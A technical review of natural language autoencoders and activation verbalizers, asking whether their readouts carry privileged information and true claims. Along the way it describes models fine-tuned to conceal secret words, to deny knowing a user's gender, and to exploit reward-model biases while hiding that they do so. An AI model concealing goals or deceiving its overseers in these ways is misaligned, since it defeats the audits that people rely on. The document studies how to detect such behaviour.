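Anthropic has used NLAs to audit Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview before their release. In the December 2026 update on the priorities of Anthropic's interpretability team, Lindsey writes that the usual way of monitoring a model, reading its outputs and written reasoning, may be getting less effective. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey says this concern makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy techniques that inspect a model's activations directly.

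The amount of computation NLAs need limits how widely they can be applied. One description takes about 500 tokens, so describing every activation at one layer of a 10,000-token transcript would require generating about five million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to cover longer transcripts in full. In their study of whether Claude Opus 4.6 recognised tests, they sampled 50 tokens from each response.

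## Do the sentences say anything the input text does not?

A readout can be correct and still reveal nothing about the target model. If the model reads an article about whales and the verbalizer writes "marine biology", anyone with the article could have written the same. Privileged information is information one can get from the target model's internal states but not from its input text or by prompting it. The first tests of verbalizers did not check whether the readouts contained any.

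### A model that sees only the text

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) repeats one of these tests and adds a baseline without access to activations. In each item, the target model reads a short phrase and the verbalizer receives the activations and has to complete a sentence. For example, the phrase might be "the reverse of the New Zealand fifty-cent coin" and the sentence to complete "The official currency of". Other items are about the sport an athlete plays, the company that developed a product or the constellation a star belongs to. An answer is correct if the right word appears in its first 20 tokens.

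The competitor was an ordinary copy of the same model, which received the phrase and the question as text. The table gives average accuracy over six categories for Patchscopes and for LIT, Pan and colleagues' training method:

| Model | LIT | Patchscopes | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.64 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.68 |

Patchscopes did worst, even though it had the most attempts at each item. The researchers patched each activation into every layer of the verbalizer in turn and counted the item as correct if any of the resulting answers was right.

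LIT and the text-only model have equal averages for Llama, but they differ on some tasks. LIT was better at naming athletes' sports (0.84 against 0.76), and the text-only model was better at naming the country a dish comes from (0.58 against 0.45). LIT may have done better on athletes because the target had already recalled the sport, or only because LIT had learned to answer briefly, which helps when the answer has to fit into 20 tokens.

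A model can get the same score on this test without any activations, so a good score is no evidence that verbalizers report information encoded in the target model. The result also doesn't show that they ignore this information.

### Recovering the text from the activations

A verbalizer doesn't see the input text, so to answer the way the text-only model does, it would have to work out the text from the activations. To test whether this is possible, Li and colleagues trained a separate model on 8.8 million passages to reconstruct a text from its activations at layer 15. They then gave the reconstructed text and the question to an ordinary Llama model, which received no activations.

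Texts reconstructed from the activations at every token position scored 95 out of 100 on BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences two texts share. Llama's average accuracy was 0.64 on both the reconstructed texts and the originals.

A single activation gave a much worse reconstruction, with a BLEU score of 13 at best. For example, "After moving into Pizza Hut Park in 2005" became "after moving to the Emirates Stadium in 2005", which keeps the kind of event but names the wrong stadium. Even so, Llama answered about 30% of the questions correctly from such texts. Patchscopes scored 38% with all its attempts, but only about 10% when the researchers patched layer 15 into a single layer of the verbalizer.

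Nikolaou and colleagues had shown that one can in principle recover the exact input from a model's activations. These experiments show that a language model can learn to recover the input well enough to answer questions about it. A verbalizer might therefore recover the gist of the text and answer from its own general knowledge, which researchers call text inversion.

*Faithful Activation Verbalization* provides further evidence that text inversion can explain good scores. It trained Qwen3-4B to write out the source text from the activations of Llama-3.1-8B, without showing it the questions. Answers to questions about the source based on these texts at first scored 0.41, below the 0.52 of a LatentQA verbalizer. After further training, the score rose above 0.6. So a model that only rewrites the input can outscore one trained to answer questions about activations. *Building Better Activation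 Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) also names text inversion as a reason oracles are hard to evaluate.

### People who do not exist

To rule out text inversion, a test needs questions whose answers are not in the input. Li and colleagues created one called PersonaQA. They invented 72 people, gave each a country of origin and favourites such as a food, a sport and a board game, and had language models write 500 biographies and interviews about each person. They fine-tuned the target model on these texts so that it learned the facts, but did not give the texts to the verbalizer. They then gave the target model the sentence "My name is", followed by one of the names, and asked the verbalizer about that person.

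The researchers made three versions of the data. In the first, the facts fit the names, so Mohammad Aziz comes from Pakistan and likes cricket. In the second, they shuffled the facts among the people, and Aziz comes from France and likes skiing. In the third, the names and the facts are both made up, and Gravos Brixuna comes from Veloria and plays Zephyrball. These are the accuracies for country of origin with Llama:

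| What the target learned | Text only | Patchscopes | LIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts that fit the names | 0.36 | 0.17 | 0.72 |
| Shuffled facts | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Made-up facts | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The second row suggests that LIT had mostly guessed from the names. The first row alone could suggest that it had read the target's knowledge, since it did twice as well there as the text-only model.

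Li and colleagues also marked LIT's answers about the target that had learned the shuffled facts against the original, unshuffled facts. LIT now scored 0.94 on country of origin. It gave the countries that the names suggest rather than the ones the target had learned, such as France for Aziz.

Patchscopes did somewhat better on two of the shuffled attributes, scoring 0.24 on sports and 0.27 on board games. But people name few sports and board games, and Patchscopes gets many attempts. A text-only model given as many attempts scored 0.19 on both.

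The zeros in the last row are weaker evidence than they seem. The target had learned the made-up facts fairly well, with 86% accuracy on country of origin, but the verbalizer had never seen the word "Veloria" and may have been unable to produce it. In all three versions, the prompt "My name is Gravos Brixuna" also doesn't require the target to recall a country. If the target didn't recall it, the verbalizer couldn't have read it out, because the fact would have been stored in the target's weights but absent from the recorded activations.

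### What if the verbalizer knows the facts?

Li and colleagues next trained the verbalizer on made-up facts, using a larger set of 200 made-up people with at most ten possible answers for each attribute. They trained the target on facts about all 200, but trained the verbalizer on facts about only 160 before training it on activations. They then tested the verbalizer on the other 40. Its training had therefore covered the vocabulary of the made-up world but given it no information about the people in the questions.

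Then they tested the same verbalizer on ordinary Llama, which knew nothing about the made-up people. If the verbalizer reported only what the target knew, it should have scored 0. These are the accuracies in the two tests:

| Attribute | LIT, target knows | LIT, target doesn't | Patchscopes, target knows | Patchscopes, target doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.24 |
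| Food | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.38 |
| Drink | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| Music | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| Sport | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| Board game | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| **Average** | **0.24** | **0.27** | **0.35** | **0.37** |

Both methods did slightly better when the target lacked the relevant information. With only 40 people in the first test, differences of a few points mean little, but the results show no sign that having that information in the target helped.

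Chance could explain much of the accuracy. Guessing evenly among ten answers gives 10% accuracy, and favouring the most common answers may give more. LIT's averages of 24% and 27% are above 10%, but the verbalizer had learned which answers were common from the 160 people in its training data. A linear probe trained on the target's activations averaged only 25% on the 40 new people, so it is unclear how much of this knowledge the activations contained. The chance level is far higher for Patchscopes, because independent guesses among ten equally likely answers at each of Llama's 32 layers would include at least one right answer 1 − 0.9³² = 97% of the time.

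Li and colleagues conclude that the verbalizer reports its own knowledge instead of the target's. The second test supports this in part, since ordinary Llama can't have supplied a made-up fact that it never learned. But the verbalizer may mostly have picked plausible answers from the vocabulary it had learned, without recalling the particular people. Before its training on activations, it could give the favourite food of 93% of the people it had learned about, so if LIT had simply reported those memories, its score would probably have been much higher than 0.45.

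The experiment with shuffled facts is therefore the clearest evidence against these verbalizers. The information in the target model and the verbalizer's own priors pointed to different answers, and the verbalizer's output matched its priors.

### Secrets that only the target has

Other verbalizers have passed tests of the same kind. Karvonen and colleagues trained their activation oracles only on original models, then tested them on fine-tuned copies. The oracles' weights contain nothing that the copies learned in fine-tuning, so the oracles can't answer from those weights alone.

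In one test, the researchers used 20 versions of Gemma-2-9B fine-tuned to play Taboo, a game in which a player gives hints about a secret word without saying it. The models did not reveal the word when the researchers demanded it. The oracle named the word correctly 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method and nearly 0% for random guessing. In another test, the target model had learned to treat its user as a man or a woman while denying that it knew the user's gender. The oracle named the gender correctly about 97% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

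A third test, in which the oracle scored 59%, is less convincing. The secret was an instruction in the prompt, written in base64, a standard text encoding. The oracle could have recovered the encoded text and decoded it itself. Anthropic also reports that prompting alone could get the target to reveal this secret, so it is not privileged information in the strict sense.

Karvonen and colleagues also built their own version of PersonaQA with shuffled facts about 100 people. The oracles for open models gave the right fact about 14% of the time, against about 5% for an untrained copy of the model. The oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. Most of the scores that Li and colleagues found with shuffled facts were lower, although the models and the data differ.

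It isn't clear how much of the 14% is guessing. An untrained copy is a poor baseline because it may not be able to read activations. A better baseline would be the same oracle reading the original model's activations on the same names, since the original model never learned the facts. The low scores may also be partly due to the target models. They answered more than 80% of open questions about the people correctly but only about 55% of yes-or-no questions, so they had not learned to use the facts flexibly.

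Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) used a much better baseline in *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*. They fine-tuned three copies of each of four open models with existing NLAs to play Taboo, with the secret words "moon", "ship" and "snow". They applied the original NLA verbalizers without further training and compared the readouts at positions where all three copies of a model had processed identical text that contained none of the secret words.

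The copy's own secret word appeared in the readouts at 12 to 25% of these positions, and another copy's word appeared at no more than 2.8%. Neither text inversion nor the verbalizer's own knowledge can explain this difference, because the text and the verbalizer were the same and only the activations differed.

This is consistent with the inequality that Pimentel and colleagues used, by which processing a sentence can't add information about it. The inequality applies to a fixed model, but here we don't know which model processed the text. If someone picks one of the three copies at random, the text gives 0 bits of information about that copy's secret word, while the activations can give up to log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits.

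One can also try to remove the text's contribution before passing the activation to the verbalizer. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, ran the original and the fine-tuned model on the same text and subtracted one activation from the other. NLA verbalizers are not trained on differences, so they first tested the method on word analogies, computing combinations such as "king" minus "man" plus "woman" from the activations for each word. At the most informative position, the readout named the fourth word of the analogy 80 to 87% of the time and rarely mentioned the subtracted word.

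The method's readouts revealed the secret word for most of the Taboo models. The most informative positions came before the user's message, which could not have supplied any clues because these models process text from left to right.

These experiments show that a verbalizer can report privileged information, but not how often it does so for an ordinary model. The researchers trained each Taboo model to conceal a single word that matters in nearly every conversation it has, which may leave an unusually clear trace. Blasi Núñez and colleagues also tried to identify models fine-tuned on harmful advice, such as risky financial tips. NLAs did better at this than a method without access to activations, but worse than the best existing methods for comparing models.

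### Finding a planted motive

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested NLAs on a task closer to a real investigation. The target was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had given a hidden motive. They first trained it on documents about a fictional University of Oxford study. The study described 52 biases supposedly shared by all reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training. One was a preference for recipes with chocolate. The researchers then trained the model to exploit 47 of these biases and to hide that it was doing so.

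An AI agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to investigate the model and find the root cause, which was the model's knowledge of these biases as a documented phenomenon. In a typical successful run, the agent asked for a recipe, noticed the chocolate and then read NLA descriptions of it as a known reward-model bias. With an NLA, agents could succeed without access to the model's training data, which they could not reliably do with earlier tools. Sparse autoencoders trained on the same general text as the NLA didn't reliably help.

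The invented study was not in the agent's conversation with the model or in the text used to train the NLA. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had made the verbalizer from a copy of the altered model, as they would when auditing a real one. They acknowledge that its weights therefore began with "implicit knowledge" of the documents. The verbalizer might have described the study even if the activation carried only information about recipes and chocolate. In PersonaQA, the verbalizer could similarly produce a country from a name alone.

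They interpret the result as evidence that NLA training brings out the altered model's latent knowledge. That is plausible, but the verbalizer also started as a copy of the altered model, so the knowledge could have been the verbalizer's own.

This doesn't matter to an auditor who wants to know what someone trained into a model. The auditor can learn that from either the verbalizer's weights or the target's activations, because both come from the same altered model. But it does matter for the claim that the target was thinking about reward models when it added chocolate to the recipe.

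One result makes it less likely that everything in the sentences came from the verbalizer's own knowledge. An NLA trained on a later layer often produced sentences about the model's specific biases but none about reward models. Its verbalizer presumably started with the same knowledge, so the difference suggests that the content of the activations mattered. But activations from different layers could also differ in how strongly they cue a verbalizer's knowledge of the study.

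To settle the question, one would vary the two models separately and use the same conversations throughout:

| Verbalizer made from | Activations from the altered model | Activations from the original model |
|---|---|---|
| The altered model | The experiment as run | Mentions of the planted cause come from the verbalizer |
| The original model | Mentions of the planted cause come from the activations | Baseline for guesses and clues in the text |

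If the altered verbalizer's output mentioned reward-model bias as often for the original model's activations as for the altered model's, the readouts in the audit would be weak evidence about the target's state. The activations must have carried something relevant if the original verbalizer's output mentioned the bias more often for the altered model than for the original one. Torrielli and colleagues made a simpler version of this second comparison by applying one verbalizer to models with different secrets.

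The test looks feasible, since Blasi Núñez and colleagues found that NLAs trained on an original model could usually rebuild the activations of lightly fine-tuned copies about as well as the original's, with a noticeable loss only for the largest of four models. A failure by the original verbalizer would be harder to interpret, because it was never trained on text about the Oxford study and can't be expected to name it. But it should be able to describe a reward model with known biases, because those ideas appeared in other text it was trained on.

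### Clues in the question

A verbalizer that answers questions can also get information from the question itself. Rewording the question was enough to shift the scores of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' oracles by about 10%. An oracle can also give a false explanation based on the question. When they asked one about a model's answer to a question on bypassing electronic locks, it gave a made-up explanation about how memorable a brand name was.

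Li and colleagues tested this with questions that contained a wrong answer. For the phrase about the New Zealand coin, they told LIT that the official currency must be the shekel, and LIT's answer confirmed it. When they suggested the forint but added that they weren't sure, LIT's answer corrected this to the New Zealand dollar. Harmless changes in wording also lowered LIT's accuracy, by 4.4 percentage points on average across four rewordings and by as much as 60% for one rewording in the category on the origins of dishes.

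This problem especially affects investigators, because their questions usually come from a suspicion. If the oracle answers yes when asked whether a model knew it was being tested, the investigator should ask the same question about activations from similar conversations without a test. If the oracle still answers yes, the answer probably comes from the question.

### Privileged information that the model may not use

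An accurate readout may only restate the input, so a test for privileged information must be stricter than a test of accuracy. Hewitt and Liang's control tasks served a similar purpose for probes. But if a verbalizer passes the stricter test, we learn only that the activation carries the information, not that the model uses it.

Suppose a target model has learned that Maria Silva's favourite board game is mancala, and an oracle correctly reads "mancala" from the target's activations on "My name is Maria Silva". The information is not in the text, so the oracle must have got it from the target. If the target then replies with a greeting, the board game may have had no effect on the reply, just as b had no effect on the output in Case 1 of the toy network.

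A Taboo model has to use its secret word somewhere, because its hints depend on that word. The word can be read from activations at many positions, including parts of the chat format that are the same in every conversation, but these readouts don't show which of the activations influence the hints.

A model also does not have to use privileged information to produce its output. The small transformers that Sharma and colleagues studied chose a closing bracket by finding the matching opening bracket, which is visible in the input. A readout that named that bracket would fail a test for privileged information, although it would correctly identify what the model used.

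## Does rebuilding the activation show that the description is true?

The tests for privileged information checked only whether readouts contained one planted fact. NLAs seem to offer a check on the whole text, because the reconstructor can rebuild the activation only if the description contains enough information. This makes it easy to conclude that the description is true.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues don't conclude from good reconstruction that a description is true. They point out that their objective doesn't require the text's meaning to be related to the activation. But they report that descriptions became more informative as reconstruction improved. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, observes that the reconstruction score is the main criterion that users of NLAs apply.

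### Identifying a state without describing it

Kristina Šekrst and Barbara Geld set out the case against this step in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The reconstruction score depends only on how close the rebuilt activation is to the original.
2. To get close, the reconstructor only needs a text that identifies which activation it is dealing with.
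3. A sentence can identify a state while saying something false about what the state does.
4. So a high score doesn't show that the sentence is true.

A description might say that the state fires on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. If the reconstructor can rebuild the activation equally well from the first claim alone, deleting the second won't change the score. Replacing the second claim with one that the model is estimating the reader's social class would change the score only as far as the new words happened to shift the rebuilt vector.

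A true description can also fail to explain anything. "The state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State" both refer to Texas, but only the first suggests how a model arrives at Austin when asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas.

The argument is valid, but it shows only that accurate reconstruction doesn't guarantee a true description. The reconstructor can already interpret English, so a true description may usually produce a closer reconstruction than a false one. Experiments are needed to measure how much true claims improve the score compared with false ones.

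Training also tends to remove clauses that don't help the reconstructor. Zhang and Turner (2026), in *How robust are natural language autoencoders to initialization?*, added the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every summary in the supervised stage. Reinforcement learning removed it from all descriptions within the first 100 of about 780 steps. They suggest this happened because the sentence used up space in descriptions limited to 150 tokens. A clause that survives training is therefore more likely to help the reconstructor, but it may help for reasons unrelated to its meaning.

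### A code in which every claim is false

An invented example shows how far meaning and reconstruction can separate. Suppose an activation consists of two numbers. The first is +1 for English text and −1 for French, and the second is +1 for polite text and −1 for rude. All four combinations are equally common, and the verbalizer and reconstructor have settled on this code:

| Input | Activation | Description | Rebuilt activation |
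|---|---|---|---|
| English, polite | (1, 1) | "A rude text in French" | (1, 1) |
| English, rude | (1, −1) | "A polite text in French" | (1, −1) |
| French, polite | (−1, 1) | "A rude text in English" | (−1, 1) |
| French, rude | (−1, −1) | "A polite text in English" | (−1, −1) |

Every rebuilt activation is exact, so FVE is 1, even though every claim about language and tone is false. A reader who took the sentences literally would get both numbers wrong each time, with a squared error of 2² + 2² = 8. Always guessing the average gives a squared error of 2, so that reader's FVE would be 1 − 8/2 = −3.

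An NLA that starts from accurate summaries is unlikely to develop this exact code, because reconstruction would at first get worse if the verbalizer began to swap "English" and "French". But once the code existed, the reconstruction loss would not correct it.

### True of the text, the activation or the computation

Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, distinguishes three things that a claim can be true of. Suppose a user asks a model about trademark rules:

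- **The input.** "The user is asking about trademarks" is a claim that anyone can check against the conversation.
- **The activation.** "This activation contains the information that the question is about trademarks" may be false even if the first claim is true, because one activation need not preserve every detail of the text.
- **The computation.** "The model is about to recommend a lawyer because the question is about trademarks" is a claim about what causes the output.

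A claim can also be false about the input but true about the activation, because the model may have misread the text. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian, readouts had already described the user as a Russian speaker. Nothing in the message indicated this, but the model seems to have represented the user that way. Counting claims that the text doesn't support can therefore overstate how often a verbalizer describes an activation incorrectly.

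Almost all of the tests so far cover only claims about the input.

### How many claims are false?

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had a second model split the readouts for Claude Opus 4.6 into separate claims and compare each one with the text. Zhang and Turner report that in this comparison, 64% of claims about the theme of the text were right, but only 28% of claims about named entities and 24% about details. Most of the false claims were related to the text. The share of false claims stayed roughly the same throughout training.

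The rates are worse for smaller models. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) evaluated four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models. Depending on the model, the input text contradicted or failed to support 76 to 93% of the NLAs' claims. In one example, the text gives a performer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The readout from the NLA for Qwen2.5-7B correctly indicated that the text was revealing someone's real name, but gave the names Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell.

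The same readouts were informative. A judge model that saw only the readout could pick the true continuation of the text from ten candidates at least 96% of the time. The judge might need only the theme to do this, so Lek and colleagues also used pairs of closely related texts, such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book". They asked the judge a question with opposite answers for the two texts, and compared how probable it considered the correct answer when given the matching readout and when given the other text's readout. In NLAs that they trained themselves, the matching readout made the correct answer about two to three times as probable at the start of reinforcement learning, and about three to eleven times as probable after a few hundred steps.

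As training went on, the readouts carried more specific information, but their claims became less reliable. Across three models, FVE had correlations of 0.78, 0.96 and 0.90 with an index of confabulation. These correlations count against the idea that more training on reconstruction would remove false claims. They don't show that better reconstruction causes false claims, because the index also counts faults in the writing, and any two quantities that rise steadily during training will correlate.

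### Starting from falsehoods

Zhang and Turner tested how much a good score depends on true claims by training two NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B. One began with Claude's usual summaries of the text. For the other, they told Claude to make every statement false. Another Claude model then judged how many of the NLAs' claims were true of the text:

| | Usual summaries | False summaries |
|---|---|---|
| FVE after supervised training | 0.61 | 0.33 |
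| FVE after reinforcement learning | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| True claims after supervised training | 21% | 0.08% |
| True claims after reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 0.7% |

By the end, the second NLA rebuilt activations almost as well as the first, though its descriptions contained about a tenth as many true claims. Reinforcement learning also made the first NLA's descriptions less truthful than they had been at the start.

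The few true words may account for most of the FVE. Claude nearly always quoted the last word of the text correctly, even when it made everything else up. When Zhang and Turner trained an NLA only on the final paragraph of each normal summary, which describes the last token, it reached an FVE of 0.67. They also suggest that the false claims may have varied with the text in a regular way and that the reconstructor learned the pattern, much as in the invented code. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations, but under either one, a high FVE is poor evidence for most of the claims in a readout.

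Both NLAs were for a small model and made far fewer true claims than the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6, even though the Opus NLA had a lower FVE (0.61).

### Changing one claim at a time

Reconstruction error might still help to sort true claims from false ones, even if it is a poor measure of whether a whole description is true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted single claims from readouts and measured how much the error rose. On average, it rose more when they deleted a true claim than a false one, and deleting a false claim raised it more if the claim was related to the text. Both trends were noisy, and the researchers conclude that the reconstructor can only weakly verify individual claims.

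Šekrst and Geld take the second trend as a sign that the score measures closeness, since a measure of truth would penalise all false claims equally. This inference is too strong, because related falsehoods often imply something true. A readout that wrongly mentions the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok* still conveys that the text is about Korean history. A bigger weakness of the deletion test is that it compares different claims. True claims are more often about themes, which may affect the reconstruction more than details do.

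Denamganaï avoided this problem by changing one claim and keeping nearly all the wording. The experiment used 40 conversations and one released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The reconstructor turned each candidate description into an activation, and Denamganaï selected the candidate whose activation was closest in direction to the real one. This test favours the NLA, because a person reading a description has no access to the real activation.

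The original description gave a lower reconstruction error than descriptions of other conversations' activations in all 320 comparisons. It gave a lower error than versions with one altered claim only 60.2% of the time, with a standard error of 6.7 points across 35 conversations. The 95% interval runs from 47% to 73%, which includes chance. In one conversation, the altered version changed only "trademark" to "copyright". On average, altering one claim increased the error by 0.06 degrees, while a light paraphrase that kept every claim increased it by 1.78 degrees. Describing a different activation increased it by almost 24 degrees.

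The 60.2% is hard to interpret because Denamganaï had to assume that the original descriptions were true. Lek and colleagues found that the text did not support 93% of the claims made by a released NLA for the same model. If an original claim was false, the test compared two false claims, and even a perfect judge of truth would score only 50% on average. If only a fifth of the claims had been true before they were altered, a perfect judge would score 0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 50% = 60%. Repeating the test with only claims that the conversation confirms would avoid this problem. The comparison of angles is less affected by it, and shows that rewording a description generally moves the reconstruction much more than changing one of its facts does.

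Dingeto instead tested whether the reconstruction depends on a given claim at all. Dingeto changed each of 1,517 specific claims from a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B to a false alternative, and counted a claim as grounded if the change clearly worsened the reconstruction. Only about 2% of the claims were grounded, although the descriptions as a whole scored 0.84 on a scale from 0 for chance to 1 for perfect. The true share is probably higher, because in a control the test detected only 28% of the topics known to be in the activation.

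The audit also suggests where false details come from. Linear probes on the same activations recovered the gist of the text about three times as well as they recovered specific facts. If a fact isn't in the activation, the verbalizer can't read it, but it has learned to write specific sentences. It can then make up a detail that fits the theme while hardly lowering the score.

### The search for a hidden code

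A verbalizer could also encode information in its choice of words, so that the reconstructor extracts something different from what a person reads. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by rewriting the descriptions. Paraphrasing them, translating them into French or shuffling their bullet points lowered FVE only slightly, and the drop didn't grow during training. Removing contradictions or condensing the text to two or three sentences lowered FVE much more, but those changes also remove information.

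Denamganaï found similar results using an outside model to paraphrase the descriptions. The typical rewrite moved the reconstruction by 2.1% of the distance to another activation's description. Shuffling the words moved it by 15.2%, so the reconstructor depends on word order, as readers of English do. About one rewrite in twenty moved it by more than 25%, and these rewrites can't be identified from the text.

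These results are good evidence against a code that depends on exact wording, but they can't exclude one that depends on meaning. In the invented example, the reconstructor could rebuild the activation as well from "an impolite text written in French" as from "a rude text in French", because it has learned to treat anything that means French as English. Detecting that kind of code requires a reader other than the reconstructor.

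Dingeto used a different reader on small models trained on synthetic stories and marketplace scenes. A program filled in every detail from a template, so the truth of each claim was known exactly. In all five runs with standard training, the reconstruction came to depend on false wording. For the affected details, the share of claims the reconstructor relied on was 30 to 80 percentage points higher than the share that were true. One of these details appeared in the text only after the activation's position, so the activation could not have contained it, and the word served only as a signal between the two models.

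A second reconstructor, trained without seeing the pair's descriptions, did not share the code. With the original reconstructor, 53 to 89% of claims about coded details were grounded, compared with 8 to 23% with the new one. The new reconstructor still relied on true claims, so it wasn't simply worse at using descriptions.

Standard training can therefore produce private codes, at least in small models with a fixed vocabulary. The closest test for larger NLAs is Audrey Anurin's, which Denamganaï summarises. One model's reconstructor could use descriptions written for another model, but roughly 20 to 60% of the improvement from reinforcement learning was lost. The descriptions are thus mostly public language, though they may include some private conventions. Differences between the two models' activations could also explain part of the loss.

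### Changing what training rewards

Lek and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the fact that the reconstructor must output a single activation. Suppose the activation is an arrow of length 1 that points right, left, up or down, equally often. The description "horizontal" is true and rules out two directions. If the reconstructor outputs the arrow pointing right, its squared error is 0 half the time and 4 the other half, which averages 2. Without a description, the same output gives four equally likely errors of 0, 4, 2 and 2, which also average 2, so the verbalizer is not rewarded for a true but partial description.

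Their alternative, Flow-NLA, also gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation, and rewards descriptions that help it remove the noise. If the noisy arrow points somewhere between right and up, the word "horizontal" settles the matter. The table compares Flow-NLA with the standard method on the share of claims that the text contradicts or doesn't support, and on how often a judge could answer questions about the text from the readout alone:

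| Target model | False or unsupported, standard | False or unsupported, Flow-NLA | Judge's accuracy, standard | Judge's accuracy, Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.7% | 71.9% | 79.7% | 80.3% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 77.8% | 60.8% | 84.2% | 83.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 81.3% | 72.8% | 77.5% | 78.4% |

The readouts stayed about as informative and contained fewer false claims, but most claims still had no support in the text. Much of the gain comes from avoiding the rise in false claims that standard training causes. The arrow example explains why training ignores some true information, but not why it would reject false claims. The code that swaps English and French would also earn a perfect score from Flow-NLA, because its sentences still identify every activation. Lek and colleagues acknowledge that their reward may favour unsupported wording.

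Dingeto proposes changing the target model instead. The method, RECAP, trains the target model alongside linear classifiers so that they can read chosen facts from its activations. In the synthetic scenes, new verbalizers then described those facts correctly almost every time, and no private codes appeared. In Pythia-160M, about 45% of the words that the verbalizer reported as being in the text were actually there, compared with 6% without RECAP.

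In Pythia-160M, the probes were more reliable than the sentences. A newly trained probe ranked the verbalizer's true claims above its false ones 96% of the time, compared with 82% without RECAP. When an adversary inserted lies chosen to keep the reconstruction score high, the score's usual penalty for a lie fell by about 87%. The probe still ranked true claims above these lies 95% of the time, whereas without RECAP it did no better than chance.

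Developers have to choose the facts in advance. They also have to keep training the model on them, because the facts become harder to read after a few hundred steps of ordinary fine-tuning. RECAP checks claims about the activation, which few other tests do, but it doesn't check claims about the computation. When Dingeto patched the activations, the model's behaviour barely changed, so the method had made the facts readable without making the model use them.

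### Reading for themes

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic are wary of single claims in NLA descriptions. They recommend reading the descriptions for their themes, giving more weight to claims that recur, and testing the resulting hypotheses with other methods. To test whether recurring claims are more reliable, they ran the NLA on the last ten tokens of each text. Claims made at the final token were more likely to be true if they had also appeared at earlier tokens.

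This advice is sensible for claims about the text, and the accuracy figures for themes and details support it. But a claim that recurs in ten descriptions has weaker support than one confirmed by ten independent sources, because the same verbalizer writes all ten descriptions from similar activations. A verbalizer that tends to make a particular wrong guess can repeat it at every position, as LIT did when it kept assigning people the countries their names suggested. Nobody has shown that recurring claims about a model's plans or beliefs are also more likely to be true.

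Šekrst and Geld object that the advice to use other methods helps least where NLAs matter most. Researchers can trace an ordinary error through the training data or the model's features, but they have no record of whether a production model has a hidden motive or an unspoken suspicion that it is being tested. Šekrst and Geld propose that NLA reports separate the words that identify a state from the words that describe its effects, and label the described effects as hypotheses until someone has tested them. They also propose that developers publish the error rate for checkable claims, as a minimum for the error rate of claims that can't be checked.

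That last proposal assumes too much. A readout may get a name in the text wrong because the activation never contained the name, while a plan that shapes the next sentence might be easy to read. Denamganaï points out that verbalizers could be either better or worse at claims about the model's own processing. To find out, researchers have to change the state that a readout describes and check whether the model then behaves as they would expect from the readout.

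## Do interventions confirm what readouts say about the model's reasons?

NLAs make such a test easy to set up because researchers can edit a description and use it to steer the target model. If a readout mentions a rabbit, for example, they can change the word to "mouse" and see what the model then writes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this in two of their case studies and used other methods to check the rest.

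### Steering with an edited readout

The procedure has four steps:

1. The verbalizer describes an activation h.
2. The researcher edits the description.
3. The reconstructor turns the original and the edited description into two activations. Subtracting the original's from the edited one's gives a difference, Δ.
4. The researcher rescales Δ to a chosen fraction α of the length of h and adds it to h:

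h′ = h + α‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖

For example, let h be (3, 4), which has length 5. Suppose the original description gives the reconstruction (0.6, 0.8) and the edited one gives (0.6, 0.7), so Δ is (0, −0.1). With α = 0.5, the researcher adds a vector of length 2.5 in the direction (0, −1), so h′ is (3, 1.5). An edit that moved the reconstruction five times as far in the same direction would give the same h′.

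The formula therefore discards the size of the difference. Denamganaï found that changing one claim in a readout hardly changed the reconstruction, but rescaling turns even a tiny difference into a steering vector half as long as the activation. So successful steering doesn't show that the edited word contributed much to the reconstruction.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first applied the procedure to a couplet. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude Opus 4.6 added "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Earlier work had found that Claude Haiku 3.5 considers rhymes such as "rabbit" before starting the second line. Readouts at the line break in Opus 4.6 also mentioned a rabbit, which suggested the same kind of planning.

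The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" throughout the readout, and steered the model only at the line break. At α of 0.5 or more, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. They count only about half of the attempts as successful, because some completions were incoherent, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

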